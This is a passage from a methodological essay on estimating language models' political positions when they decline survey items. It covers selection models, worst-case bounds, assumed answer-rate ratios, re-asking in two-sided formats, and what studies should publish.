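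The method deals with people missing from the whole survey. Its closest counterpart here is a language model that an analyst excludes because it refuses most of a questionnaire, like the four excluded from the Swiss study. But survey researchers know the size and make-up of the population they are extrapolating to, and no such population of language models exists. Grading reluctance is easier to apply to single items. A response could count as more reluctant if it comes with disclaimers or only after a strict instruction to choose. The grade would be useful only if it varied, and Lafférs and colleagues rejected two other measures of cooperation because nearly everyone gave the same answer.

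### How much the estimates change

Modelling non-answers makes little difference in some studies and a substantial one in others. Klingler and colleagues compared their placements of the nine political figures and institutions with those from an older method, which cannot use non-answers. The two sets agreed almost perfectly, with an R² of about 0.99.

That is reassuring about the placements, with two reservations. When the points fall into two distant groups, as Democrats and Republicans do, R² can be high even if the order within each group is wrong. For example, if three figures lie at −1, −0.9 and −0.8 and five lie at equal intervals from +0.6 to +1, a method that reversed the order within both groups would still reach an R² of 0.92. More importantly, each placement rests on the answers of hundreds of people, whose individual errors partly cancel, whereas a language model's position rests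 on its own answers.

Missing votes seem to have hidden disagreement among Republicans in the US House of 1907–1909, before the party's revolt against Speaker Joseph Cannon. *Evidence of absence* (2017), an MIT master's thesis, reaches this conclusion by imputing those votes. The pattern was more common among members who had not joined the Insurgents, the party's rebels, and who faced the strongest cross-pressure. Imputed votes are predictions, so the size of the hidden differences depends on the imputation. The direction of the finding is still relevant to language models, since a group of models could look politically alike because each withholds the answers on which it differs from the others.

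The gains look smaller in the modern Senate. *Computational Efficient and Minimax Optimal Nonignorable Matrix Completion* (2025) tests a method that predicts the empty cells of a table while allowing for non-ignorable gaps. On Senate votes from 2009 to 2014, the method had the lowest error on all three measures, about 2% lower than the next-best method's on one and 6% lower on the others. These are prediction errors and don't directly measure the accuracy of estimated positions.

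Most of the gaps in this table must also come from people who were not in office at the time, rather than from abstentions. The table has 139 senators, 1,648 bills and 159,186 votes, so about 31% of its cells are empty. But the Senate has only 100 seats, which allows at most 164,800 votes on that many bills, so senators cast about 97% of the votes they could have. Some of the improvement may come from handling turnover better.

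Agreement between two treatments of missing data is weak evidence when both make the same assumption. *Parapolitics and Roll-Call Voting in Colombia* (2025) reports consistent positions whether it drops missing votes or imputes them. The imputation assumes the votes are missing at random, so it fills the gaps with what the observed votes predict. The two sets of positions would therefore agree even if members had withheld every vote that broke with their party.

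### What language models would have to supply

A propensity model needs many distinct language models, because it estimates the correlation between position and propensity across them. Even if the analyst knew every position and propensity exactly and found a correlation of zero, the 95% interval would run from −0.81 to +0.81 with 6 language models. It would be ±0.57 with 12, ±0.30 with 43, and ±0.20 with 100. In a small sample, the prior on the correlation largely determines whether reticence shifts a model's estimated position left or right.

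Tuned versions of one base model provide less information than the same number of independently trained models, because they share most of their training. Repeated runs improve the estimate of this correlation only if the individual traits are poorly measured. Counting the 630 runs in Wachter's study as separate respondents would shrink the interval from ±0.81 to ±0.08 without adding evidence.

Repeated runs are useful for a different purpose, which requires nesting them within language models in the equations. The language model then

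- favours the right side if a × (position − b) + u + e₁ is above zero
- answers if propensity − d + v + e₂ is above zero

The new terms u and v are effects specific to one language model on one item that persist across runs, while e₁ and e₂ change from run to run. Withholding can occur at either level. A model may refuse in the runs where it happens to lean right, which correlates e₁ with e₂. It may also always refuse the few items on which it is further right than its position suggests, which correlates u with v. Running each item several times helps separate lasting refusals from occasional ones. But if v is so low that the model never answers an item, even 1,000 runs provide no information about u.

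The questionnaire also needs items that every language model answers. These items allow each model's position to be estimated without distortion from its refusals, and they place models that often refuse on the same scale as those that rarely do. Without them, two models may have answered almost entirely different questions, and comparing their positions would depend entirely on the assumed equations.

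Items that everyone answers tend to be uncontroversial, however, and uncontroversial items provide little information about position. For a respondent at −1 and items with a = 2, a contested question with b = 0 gives about 43 times as much information as a fringe question with b = +2. Better candidates are items that divide people by politics without naming a sensitive topic, such as how a city should spend a small budget surplus. The analyst would also have to check that answers to these items and to sensitive ones reflect the same left–right position.

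Correcting for non-answering that depends on the answer also requires a variable that affects whether the model answers but not which side it takes. Such a variable is easier to create for language models than for people, because the experimenter can randomise the prompt's wording in every run. Bailey (2025), in *Countering non-ignorable nonresponse in survey models with randomized response instruments*, explains that randomisation makes it easier to defend the claim that the variable has no direct effect on the outcome, and increases statistical power.

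One candidate is a sentence telling the language model that it may decline, added to a random half of the runs. In the example with ρ = +0.5, the right share falls from 67% to 56% as answering rises from 50% to 84%. With about 250 independent runs in each condition, that difference would be twice its standard error. Those 500 runs would cost very little compared with recruiting 500 people.

Even if the sentence permitting the language model to decline is randomised, it may change which side the model takes. Permission to decline could make the model more cautious in general, and caution might favour one side. If removing the permission moved the model's answers left by 0.29 on the normal scale, the right share would also fall from 67% to 56%, even though the model had not withheld answers selectively. The items that every model answers offer a partial check. The sentence is unsuitable if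 it changes the side taken on those items, but even if it doesn't, it could still change the side taken on more sensitive ones.

Bailey's approach also assumes that the variable's effect on responding does not interact with the outcome. Here, the sentence must affect the readiness to give left-wing and right-wing answers equally on the scale of the answering equation. "You may decline" might meet this condition, but "Conservative opinions are welcome here" would not, because it encourages answers from one side.

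Using a single ρ for all language models would also be a mistake. If half of them withhold right-leaning answers and the other half withhold left-leaning ones to the same degree, the common estimate will be near zero and the statistical model will correct none of their positions. Letting ρ differ between language models solves this, but then the prompt variable has to change the answering rate of each one. If a language model refuses 95% of the time with or without permission, its estimated ρ will come from the prior or from information borrowed from other language models.

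When these ingredients are missing, the software may still produce an estimate. Consider the language model that answered in half of its runs, with 67% of those answers right-leaning. A selection model would place it at +0.43 if the prior held ρ close to zero, and at 0.00 if the prior favoured +0.5. Both estimates could have narrow intervals. An analyst can detect the problem by refitting the selection model with different priors on ρ. If the estimated position moves with the prior, the answers have not determined it.

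## Bounds, sensitivity analysis and re-asking

An analyst might hope to choose between assumptions about the missing answers by checking which one fits the data best. This fails because different assumptions can fit the observed answers equally well. Take the 24-item record with 6 right answers, 6 left answers and 12 non-answers:

| Right and left answers if it always took a side | Right answers it gives | Left answers it gives | Record this predicts | Position |
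| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 6 and 18 | all | a third | 6 right, 6 left, 12 non-answers | −1.10 |
| 12 and 12 | half | half | 6 right, 6 left, 12 non-answers | 0.00 |
| 18 and 6 | a third | all | 6 right, 6 left, 12 non-answers | +1.10 |

All three explanations predict exactly the record the analyst has, so they have the same likelihood. Ten times as many items in the same proportions would narrow the interval around each position without favouring any of the explanations.

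### Why fit cannot decide

Molenberghs, Beunckens and colleagues (2008), in *Every missingness not at random model has a missingness at random counterpart*, prove that this problem is general. For any model in which answers are missing not at random, there is another in which they are missing at random and which fits the observed data equally well. The proof splits the probability of the whole table, missing answers included, into two factors:

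Pr(observed answers, pattern of gaps) × Pr(missing answers | observed answers, pattern of gaps)

The analyst can check only the first factor against the data. The second comes entirely from the model's assumptions, so the analyst can replace it with Pr(missing answers | observed answers), which makes the answers missing at random. This doesn't change the fit, because the probabilities of all possible missing answers add up to 1 in either version.

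A significance test can still favour a non-ignorable model over an ignorable one, but the test assumes that the non-ignorable model is correct. The theorem also explains why Rosas and colleagues tell analysts to use theory to decide whether to model non-response.

Using items that vary in discrimination (a) may help separate a language model's position from its selective non-response, provided the answer-rate ratio is the same for all items. Such a ratio adds the same amount to the log-odds of a right-leaning answer on every item, whereas the model's position matters more on items with high discrimination. Suppose 50% of a model's answers are right-leaning on items with a = 1, and 18% on items with a = 4, all with b = 0. No single position produces both figures if the ratio is 1, but a position of −0.5 with a ratio of 1.65 does. The same percentages could also appear if the model withholds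 nothing selectively, but the values of a were estimated from people and are wrong for language models.

Molenberghs and colleagues illustrate the theorem with a survey whose true result later became known. In 1990, a month before Slovenia voted on independence, the government asked people whether they favoured independence and whether they would vote. Staying at home would count as a no. About a quarter of the 2,074 respondents said "don't know" to at least one question. Under nine models of these missing answers, the estimated yes share ranged from 74.1% to 89.2%. Some of the nine fitted the observed answers perfectly but gave widely different estimates for the missing ones.

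When Molenberghs and colleagues replaced the four best-fitting models with their at-random counterparts, all four gave an estimate of 89.2%, close to the actual vote of 88.5%. They conclude that an at-random model is a sensible main analysis. That is reasonable for this survey, but the evidence for it came from the vote and could not have come from model fit. Language models have no comparable vote to check estimates against, so an analyst has to report the uncertainty or collect new answers.

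### Worst-case bounds

The simplest way to report the uncertainty is to fill in every missing answer first with left and then with right. The economist Charles Manski is closely associated with such worst-case bounds, which require no assumption about why answers are missing. In the 24-item example, where the true position is always −1.10, they give:

| Record | Every non-answer left | Every non-answer right |
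| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 right, 9 left, 12 non-answers | −1.95 | +0.51 |
| 6 right, 6 left, 12 non-answers | −1.10 | +1.10 |
| 2 right, 10 left, 12 non-answers | −2.40 | +0.34 |

Each range contains the true position, but none of them shows which side of centre the language model is on. Bounds are much more useful when non-answers are rare. The next table uses 200 items with a = 1 and b = 0, and a model that gives one right answer for every three left ones:

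| Share of non-answers | Range of positions |
| --- | --- |
| 2% | −1.13 to −1.02 |
| 10% | −1.24 to −0.73 |
| 50% | −1.95 to +0.51 |
| 90% | −3.66 to +2.51 |

If 10% of answers are missing, the model is clearly left of centre whatever those answers would have been. The bounds rule out almost nothing when 90% are missing, which is close to GPT-3.5's avoidance rate in Wachter's study.

In the *Washington Post* test, with a = 1 and b = 0 for every question, GPT-5.5 gave five both-sides answers, which leave its position between −3.37 and −1.39. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave 28, and its position could be anything up to +2.64. The bounds therefore establish that GPT-5.5 leaned left in that test, but not which of the two models was further left.

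Bounds can also show that an estimate is wrong. In the Slovenian survey, filling in the missing answers with no and then with yes gives a range from 69% to just over 90%. Leaving out everyone with a "don't know" gives 92.8%, which is above the range. The omitted respondents included 86 whose one definite answer, that they opposed independence or did not plan to vote, already made them a no. An analyst who excludes a whole language model for refusing too many items also discards observed answers.

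The bounds allow for missing answers but not for sampling error. Adding 95% intervals at each end widens the range for the record with 3 right and 9 left answers from [−1.95, +0.51] to [−3.16, +1.34]. The analyst should also hold the item parameters fixed, because if the software re-estimates them from the filled-in table, the two fillings may no longer give the most extreme positions.

An assumption about direction can narrow the range a great deal. If the analyst assumes that a language model withholds right answers at least as often as left ones, its position can't be to the left of the estimate that leaves out non-answers. The range for the same record then shrinks to −1.10 to +0.51.

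### Assuming a ratio

Sensitivity analysis replaces the two extreme cases with a series of plausible ones. The analyst assumes a value for the answer-rate ratio (above 1 if the language model withholds left answers more often than right ones) and corrects the estimate:

corrected position = estimate without non-answers − ln(assumed ratio) / a

For the three records with a = 1, this gives:

| Assumed ratio | 3 right, 9 left | 6 right, 6 left | 2 right, 10 left |
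| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1/3 | 0.00 | +1.10 | −0.51 |
| 1/2 | −0.41 | +0.69 | −0.92 |
| 1 | −1.10 | 0.00 | −1.61 |
| 2 | −1.79 | −0.69 | −2.30 |
| 3 | impossible | −1.10 | impossible |

A ratio of 3 moves the second record from 0.00 to its true position of −1.10. The other two records can't have a ratio of 3, because they have too few non-answers to account for that many missing left answers. The largest ratio a record allows is (left answers + non-answers) / left answers, and the smallest is right answers / (right answers + non-answers). Putting these two limits into the correction reproduces the worst-case bounds.

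If items differ in discrimination, the analyst can refit the scaling model with the logarithm of the assumed ratio added as a fixed term. If the item parameters are estimated from the language models themselves, the analyst has to vary the ratio between language models, because a shared ratio would mostly just shift the estimated item difficulties.

The hard part is choosing which ratios to try. Earlier evidence gives a rough starting point. Potter and colleagues found compliance rates of 72% for content favouring the right and 84% for content favouring the left, a ratio of 0.86, which amounts to only 0.15 on items with a = 1. But the models they tested were older and the requests specified the side, so ratios further from 1 are plausible for models that choose their own side. An analyst who fixes the list of ratios before seeing the positions can't pick the ones that give a convenient result.

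Lafférs and colleagues similarly present their survey corrections side by side for assumed non-response rates of 20%, 50% and 70%, so readers can see which results depend on the rate. With language models, the analyst knows the rate of non-answers and so would vary the ratio instead.

When a study ranks language models, readers also need to know how large an imbalance would reverse the ranking. Suppose that, without non-answers, model A is at −0.60 and model B at −0.89. They change places when B's ratio divided by A's equals

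exp(−a × distance between the estimates)

With a = 1 and a distance of 0.29, the threshold is 0.75. The study could report that B is to the left of A unless B's answer-rate ratio is less than three quarters of A's. The threshold falls to 0.56 with a = 2 and 0.31 with a = 4, so rankings based on sharply discriminating items are harder to overturn.

The analyst can then check whether such a ratio is possible given B's answers. If A answered all 200 items and B answered 190, with 55 right-leaning and 135 left-leaning answers, B's ratio can't be below 55/65, or about 0.85, so B's missing answers can't change the order of the two estimates. If B had left 40 items unanswered, the order could be wrong.

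### Asking again in another format

An analyst can easily ask a language model the same question again without the option of abstaining to see which side it chooses, whereas parliaments don't repeat votes for this purpose. The analyst can put each item in two ordinary survey formats, in separate conversations. One version offers only the two sides, and the other adds "prefer not to answer". A third can add a midpoint such as "neither agree nor disagree", which shows whether the model chooses the midpoint on the same items where it opts out.

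If the two-sided version gets an answer every time, the ratio follows from the odds of a right answer in the two versions:

answer-rate ratio = odds of a right answer with the opt-out / odds of a right answer without it

A language model might give 6 right and 6 left answers when it may decline, and 6 right and 18 left answers when it has only two options. Its right-to-left odds are 1 in the first case and 1/3 in the second, so the odds ratio is 3. The analyst doesn't have to match individual answers, so the method also works for a model that switches sides from run to run.

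The analyst should compute the ratio for each item before averaging the logarithms. Suppose a language model takes the right side of item A in 80 of 100 two-sided runs, and of item B in 20 of 100. When it may decline, it answers A 90% of the time and B 10% of the time, whichever side it would take. The ratio is 1 for both items. But the pooled counts are 74 right and 26 left answers with the opt-out, against 100 and 100 without it, so the pooled ratio is 2.8, and refusals that depend only on the topic would appear to depend on the side.

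Estimating the ratio precisely also takes a lot of data. In the 24-item example, one run in each format gives a 95% interval from 0.7 to 13 around the estimate of 3. Twenty times as many independent answers would narrow it to between 2.2 and 4.2. Repeated runs of the same item often give similar answers, so adding items usually narrows the interval more than adding runs.

All of this assumes that the format may change whether the language model takes a side, but not which side it takes. If the assumption holds, the two-sided answers already give the position without bias from selective non-answering, and the ratio shows how misleading the other format would have been. If it fails, the calculation cannot separate changes of side from selective withholding. For example, a two-sided format that lowers the log-odds of a right-leaning answer by 0.7 would double the estimated ratio even if the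 model had withheld nothing.

Worst-case bounds provide a partial test of the assumption that the answer format does not affect which side a model takes. Suppose a model with an opt-out gives the right-leaning answer to an item in 40% of runs, the left-leaning answer in 10% and neither in 50%. If the assumption holds, the version without the opt-out should produce between 40% and 90% right-leaning answers. A figure of 25% would mean that removing the opt-out changed which side the model took in some runs. A figure inside the range is compatible with the assumption but does not prove it.

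Some language models will still decline an item that offers only two options. The analyst can count those responses as non-answers and recompute the bounds on the model's position. If re-asking reduces non-answers from 50% to 10%, the range in the earlier example shrinks from 2.46 units to 0.51.

### Does the format change the side?

The best-known test of format effects, *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024), used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements, four answer options and no midpoint. When the prompt listed the options without telling the models to choose one, five of the ten language models gave at most one valid answer. The most compliant, a version of Mistral 7B, gave valid answers to 75.8% of the statements.

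Of 100 invalid responses read closely, only 6% were refusals, while 63% argued for both sides and 22% for one side. Coding them all simply as "invalid" would therefore have hidden some responses that visibly leaned one way.

Röttger and colleagues then compared GPT-3.5's and Mistral 7B's multiple-choice answers with their free text, such as a blog post giving an opinion on the statement. The prompts in both formats told the model to take a side, and non-answers were rare, making up 1.9% of GPT-3.5's multiple-choice responses and 8.7% of its free-text responses. Yet GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in multiple choice and mostly disagreed in free text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreement to agreement on any statement.

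The answer format changed which side these two models took. Too few answers are missing for selective withholding to explain changes this large. The answers were also sensitive to wording: with multiple choice alone, paraphrasing the question led GPT-3.5 to contradict itself on 23 statements. But random sensitivity to wording cannot explain why all 19 changes between formats went the same way. If each change were equally likely to go either way, the chance of that would be about 1 in 260,000.

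An analyst who used these two formats to estimate the ratio would have got it wrong. For example, a language model might give 20 right and 40 left answers to 60 multiple-choice items. In free text, 12 of the left answers become right and 6 of the right answers become left, which makes 26 right and 34 left. The formula gives a ratio of 1.5, although the model answered every item in both formats.

Every majority change was from agreeing to disagreeing, so the models may have been saying yes too readily in multiple choice, or no too readily in free text. About two thirds of the changes on economic statements moved the models to the right, as we would expect if agreeing was the left-wing answer to two thirds of the statements whose answers changed. If either tendency explains the changes, much of this shift would cancel out on a questionnaire with as many right-wing statements as left-wing ones.

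Reversed wording can check for yes-saying directly. *Measuring Political Stance and Consistency in Large Language Models* (2026) asks each question in two contrasting forms, for example whether Russia was justified in starting its war in Ukraine and whether it was unjustified. A yes to both reveals yes-saying. The check works only if the two forms are true opposites. Another pair asks whether men and women should have the same rights, and whether men should have more rights than women. A respondent who thinks that women should have more rights could consistently say no to both. *Framing the Narrative* adds open text to its five-point scale, partly because yes-saying may distort the scale.

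Newer work confirms that format matters, but findings on its effect are mixed. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values, reviews some studies in which forced choice made models' leanings look weaker and others in which results were fairly consistent across formats. It also cites a warning from survey research that forced choice "may substitute one type of response effect for another", and evidence that option layout can alter a scale's thresholds. If so, an item's difficulty may differ between formats.

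The size of the effect also depends on the language model. *Revisiting Noise in Natural Language Processing for Computational Social Science* (2025) compared open and closed answers to the same 62 statements. The gap was generally much larger for OLMo, an open model, than for the others, and Llama 3's gap widened when the prompt gave it a "far right" identity. An analyst therefore can't measure the format effect on one model and subtract it from the other models' results. In *PoliticsBench*, Khetan and Khetan (2026) found that models committed to a stance more firmly in longer role-play scenarios than when asked directly, while their average lean hardly moved between the first and last stages.

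Switching from multiple choice to a blog post changes much more than the chance to decline. Marcuzzi, Ning and colleagues (2026), in *To Compare, or Not to Compare*, come closer to the design that the ratio requires, because they changed only one option. They asked ten language models questions that force a choice between two groups or two stereotypes, then repeated them with a third option, "Prefer not to answer". Their subject is social bias instead of politics, but the same logic applies. They describe the extra option's effect on the remaining answers as marginal, rarely exceeding five percentage points.

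Their results for gender are less uniform than this summary. They measure the gap between the shares of the two sides among answers that take one. The gap changed by at least five points in 23 of the 50 combinations of model and test. Fifteen of the 23 were on two tests, BBQ and DiscrimEval-Gen, where models used the opt-out most. The shares below follow from the published gaps if each model's lean kept its direction, and the ratio compares the answer rate for the favoured side with the rate for the other:

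| Language model and test | Chose the opt-out | Favoured side without opt-out | Favoured side with opt-out | Implied ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B, RedditBias | 43.6% | 84.2% | 85.4% | 1.10 |
| Llama 4 Scout, DiscrimEval-Gen | 38.4% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 1.34 |
| Qwen3.6-35B, BBQ | 95.3% | 67.1% | 52.7% | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, DiscrimEval-Gen | 91.9% | 88.7% | 66.3% | 0.25 |

When Qwen3-30B could decline, it did so more than two fifths of the time on RedditBias, yet its remaining answers split almost as they did when it had to answer, so dropping the non-answers would have done little harm. By contrast, an analyst who saw only the answers Llama 3.1 70B gave when it could decline would greatly underestimate its lean.

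The ratios may be low because the few questions these models still answered were ones on which they had no strong lean, rather than because they withheld answers for their favoured side. The figures pool many questions, but counts for each question would separate the two explanations.

The instruction to reason can also affect the gap. When Marcuzzi and colleagues replaced "Please reason step by step" with a prompt for an immediate answer, GPT-OSS-120B's gap on RedditBias fell from 77 points to 0. An analyst who lets a model reason in one format but not the other would also be measuring the effect of reasoning.

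Röttger and colleagues make the more basic objection that if a language model takes a side only when instructed to, its choice is poor evidence about the model. This objection is strong against a study that presents forced answers as the model's ordinary position, but weaker when the study aims to estimate the forced choice itself or the answers missing from the unforced format. Even then, the best prompts to compare differ by one option and keep the wording, the order of the sides and the reasoning instruction the same.

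### What a study should publish

Readers need the counts behind an estimate to redo it. For every language model, item and format, a study should publish the number of left-leaning answers, right-leaning answers, midpoint answers, both-sides answers, refusals and technical failures. It should count first attempts separately from retries. An overall refusal rate is not enough, because a refusal's effect on the estimate depends on the item.

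A study should publish its labelling rule with the counts, including the exact instructions to any AI judge, the judge's version and its agreement with human coders for each label. If the study discards uncertain labels, it should also publish how many it discarded from each category. Faulborn and colleagues report the total, about a third of their data, but a reader would need the totals for each side to calculate the resulting ratio.

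Readers also need to know which answer to each item counts as right-wing, which isn't always obvious. Two members of Faulborn's team independently judged whether agreeing with each statement was left-wing or right-wing, and they disagreed about some statements (Cohen's kappa was 0.77). The item parameters, the anchors and any prior belong in the same file.

Researchers can easily publish their prompts and sampling settings, but they often haven't. Röttger and colleagues found 12 studies that used the Political Compass Test on language models. Eight of them did not report their generation settings, and only three tested robustness beyond repeating the same prompts. Faulborn and colleagues did better, using 30 prompt versions for each statement, made from ten introductions and three wordings.

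The results themselves can fit in a short table. For the language model with 6 right answers, 6 left answers and 12 non-answers, which then gave 6 right and 18 left answers in a two-sided format, it would be:

| Treatment | Estimated position |
| --- | --- |
| Non-answers left out | 0.00 |
| Worst-case bounds | −1.10 to +1.10 |
| Assumed ratios from 1/2 to 2 | −0.69 to +0.69 |
| Two-sided format | −1.10 |

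The last row lies outside the range for the assumed ratios, so either the model withheld left-leaning answers more selectively than the analyst had allowed for, or the format changed which side the model took. The item counts would help to tell which. For 12 language models, 100 items and six kinds of response, there are 7,200 counts per format, which would fit in one spreadsheet.
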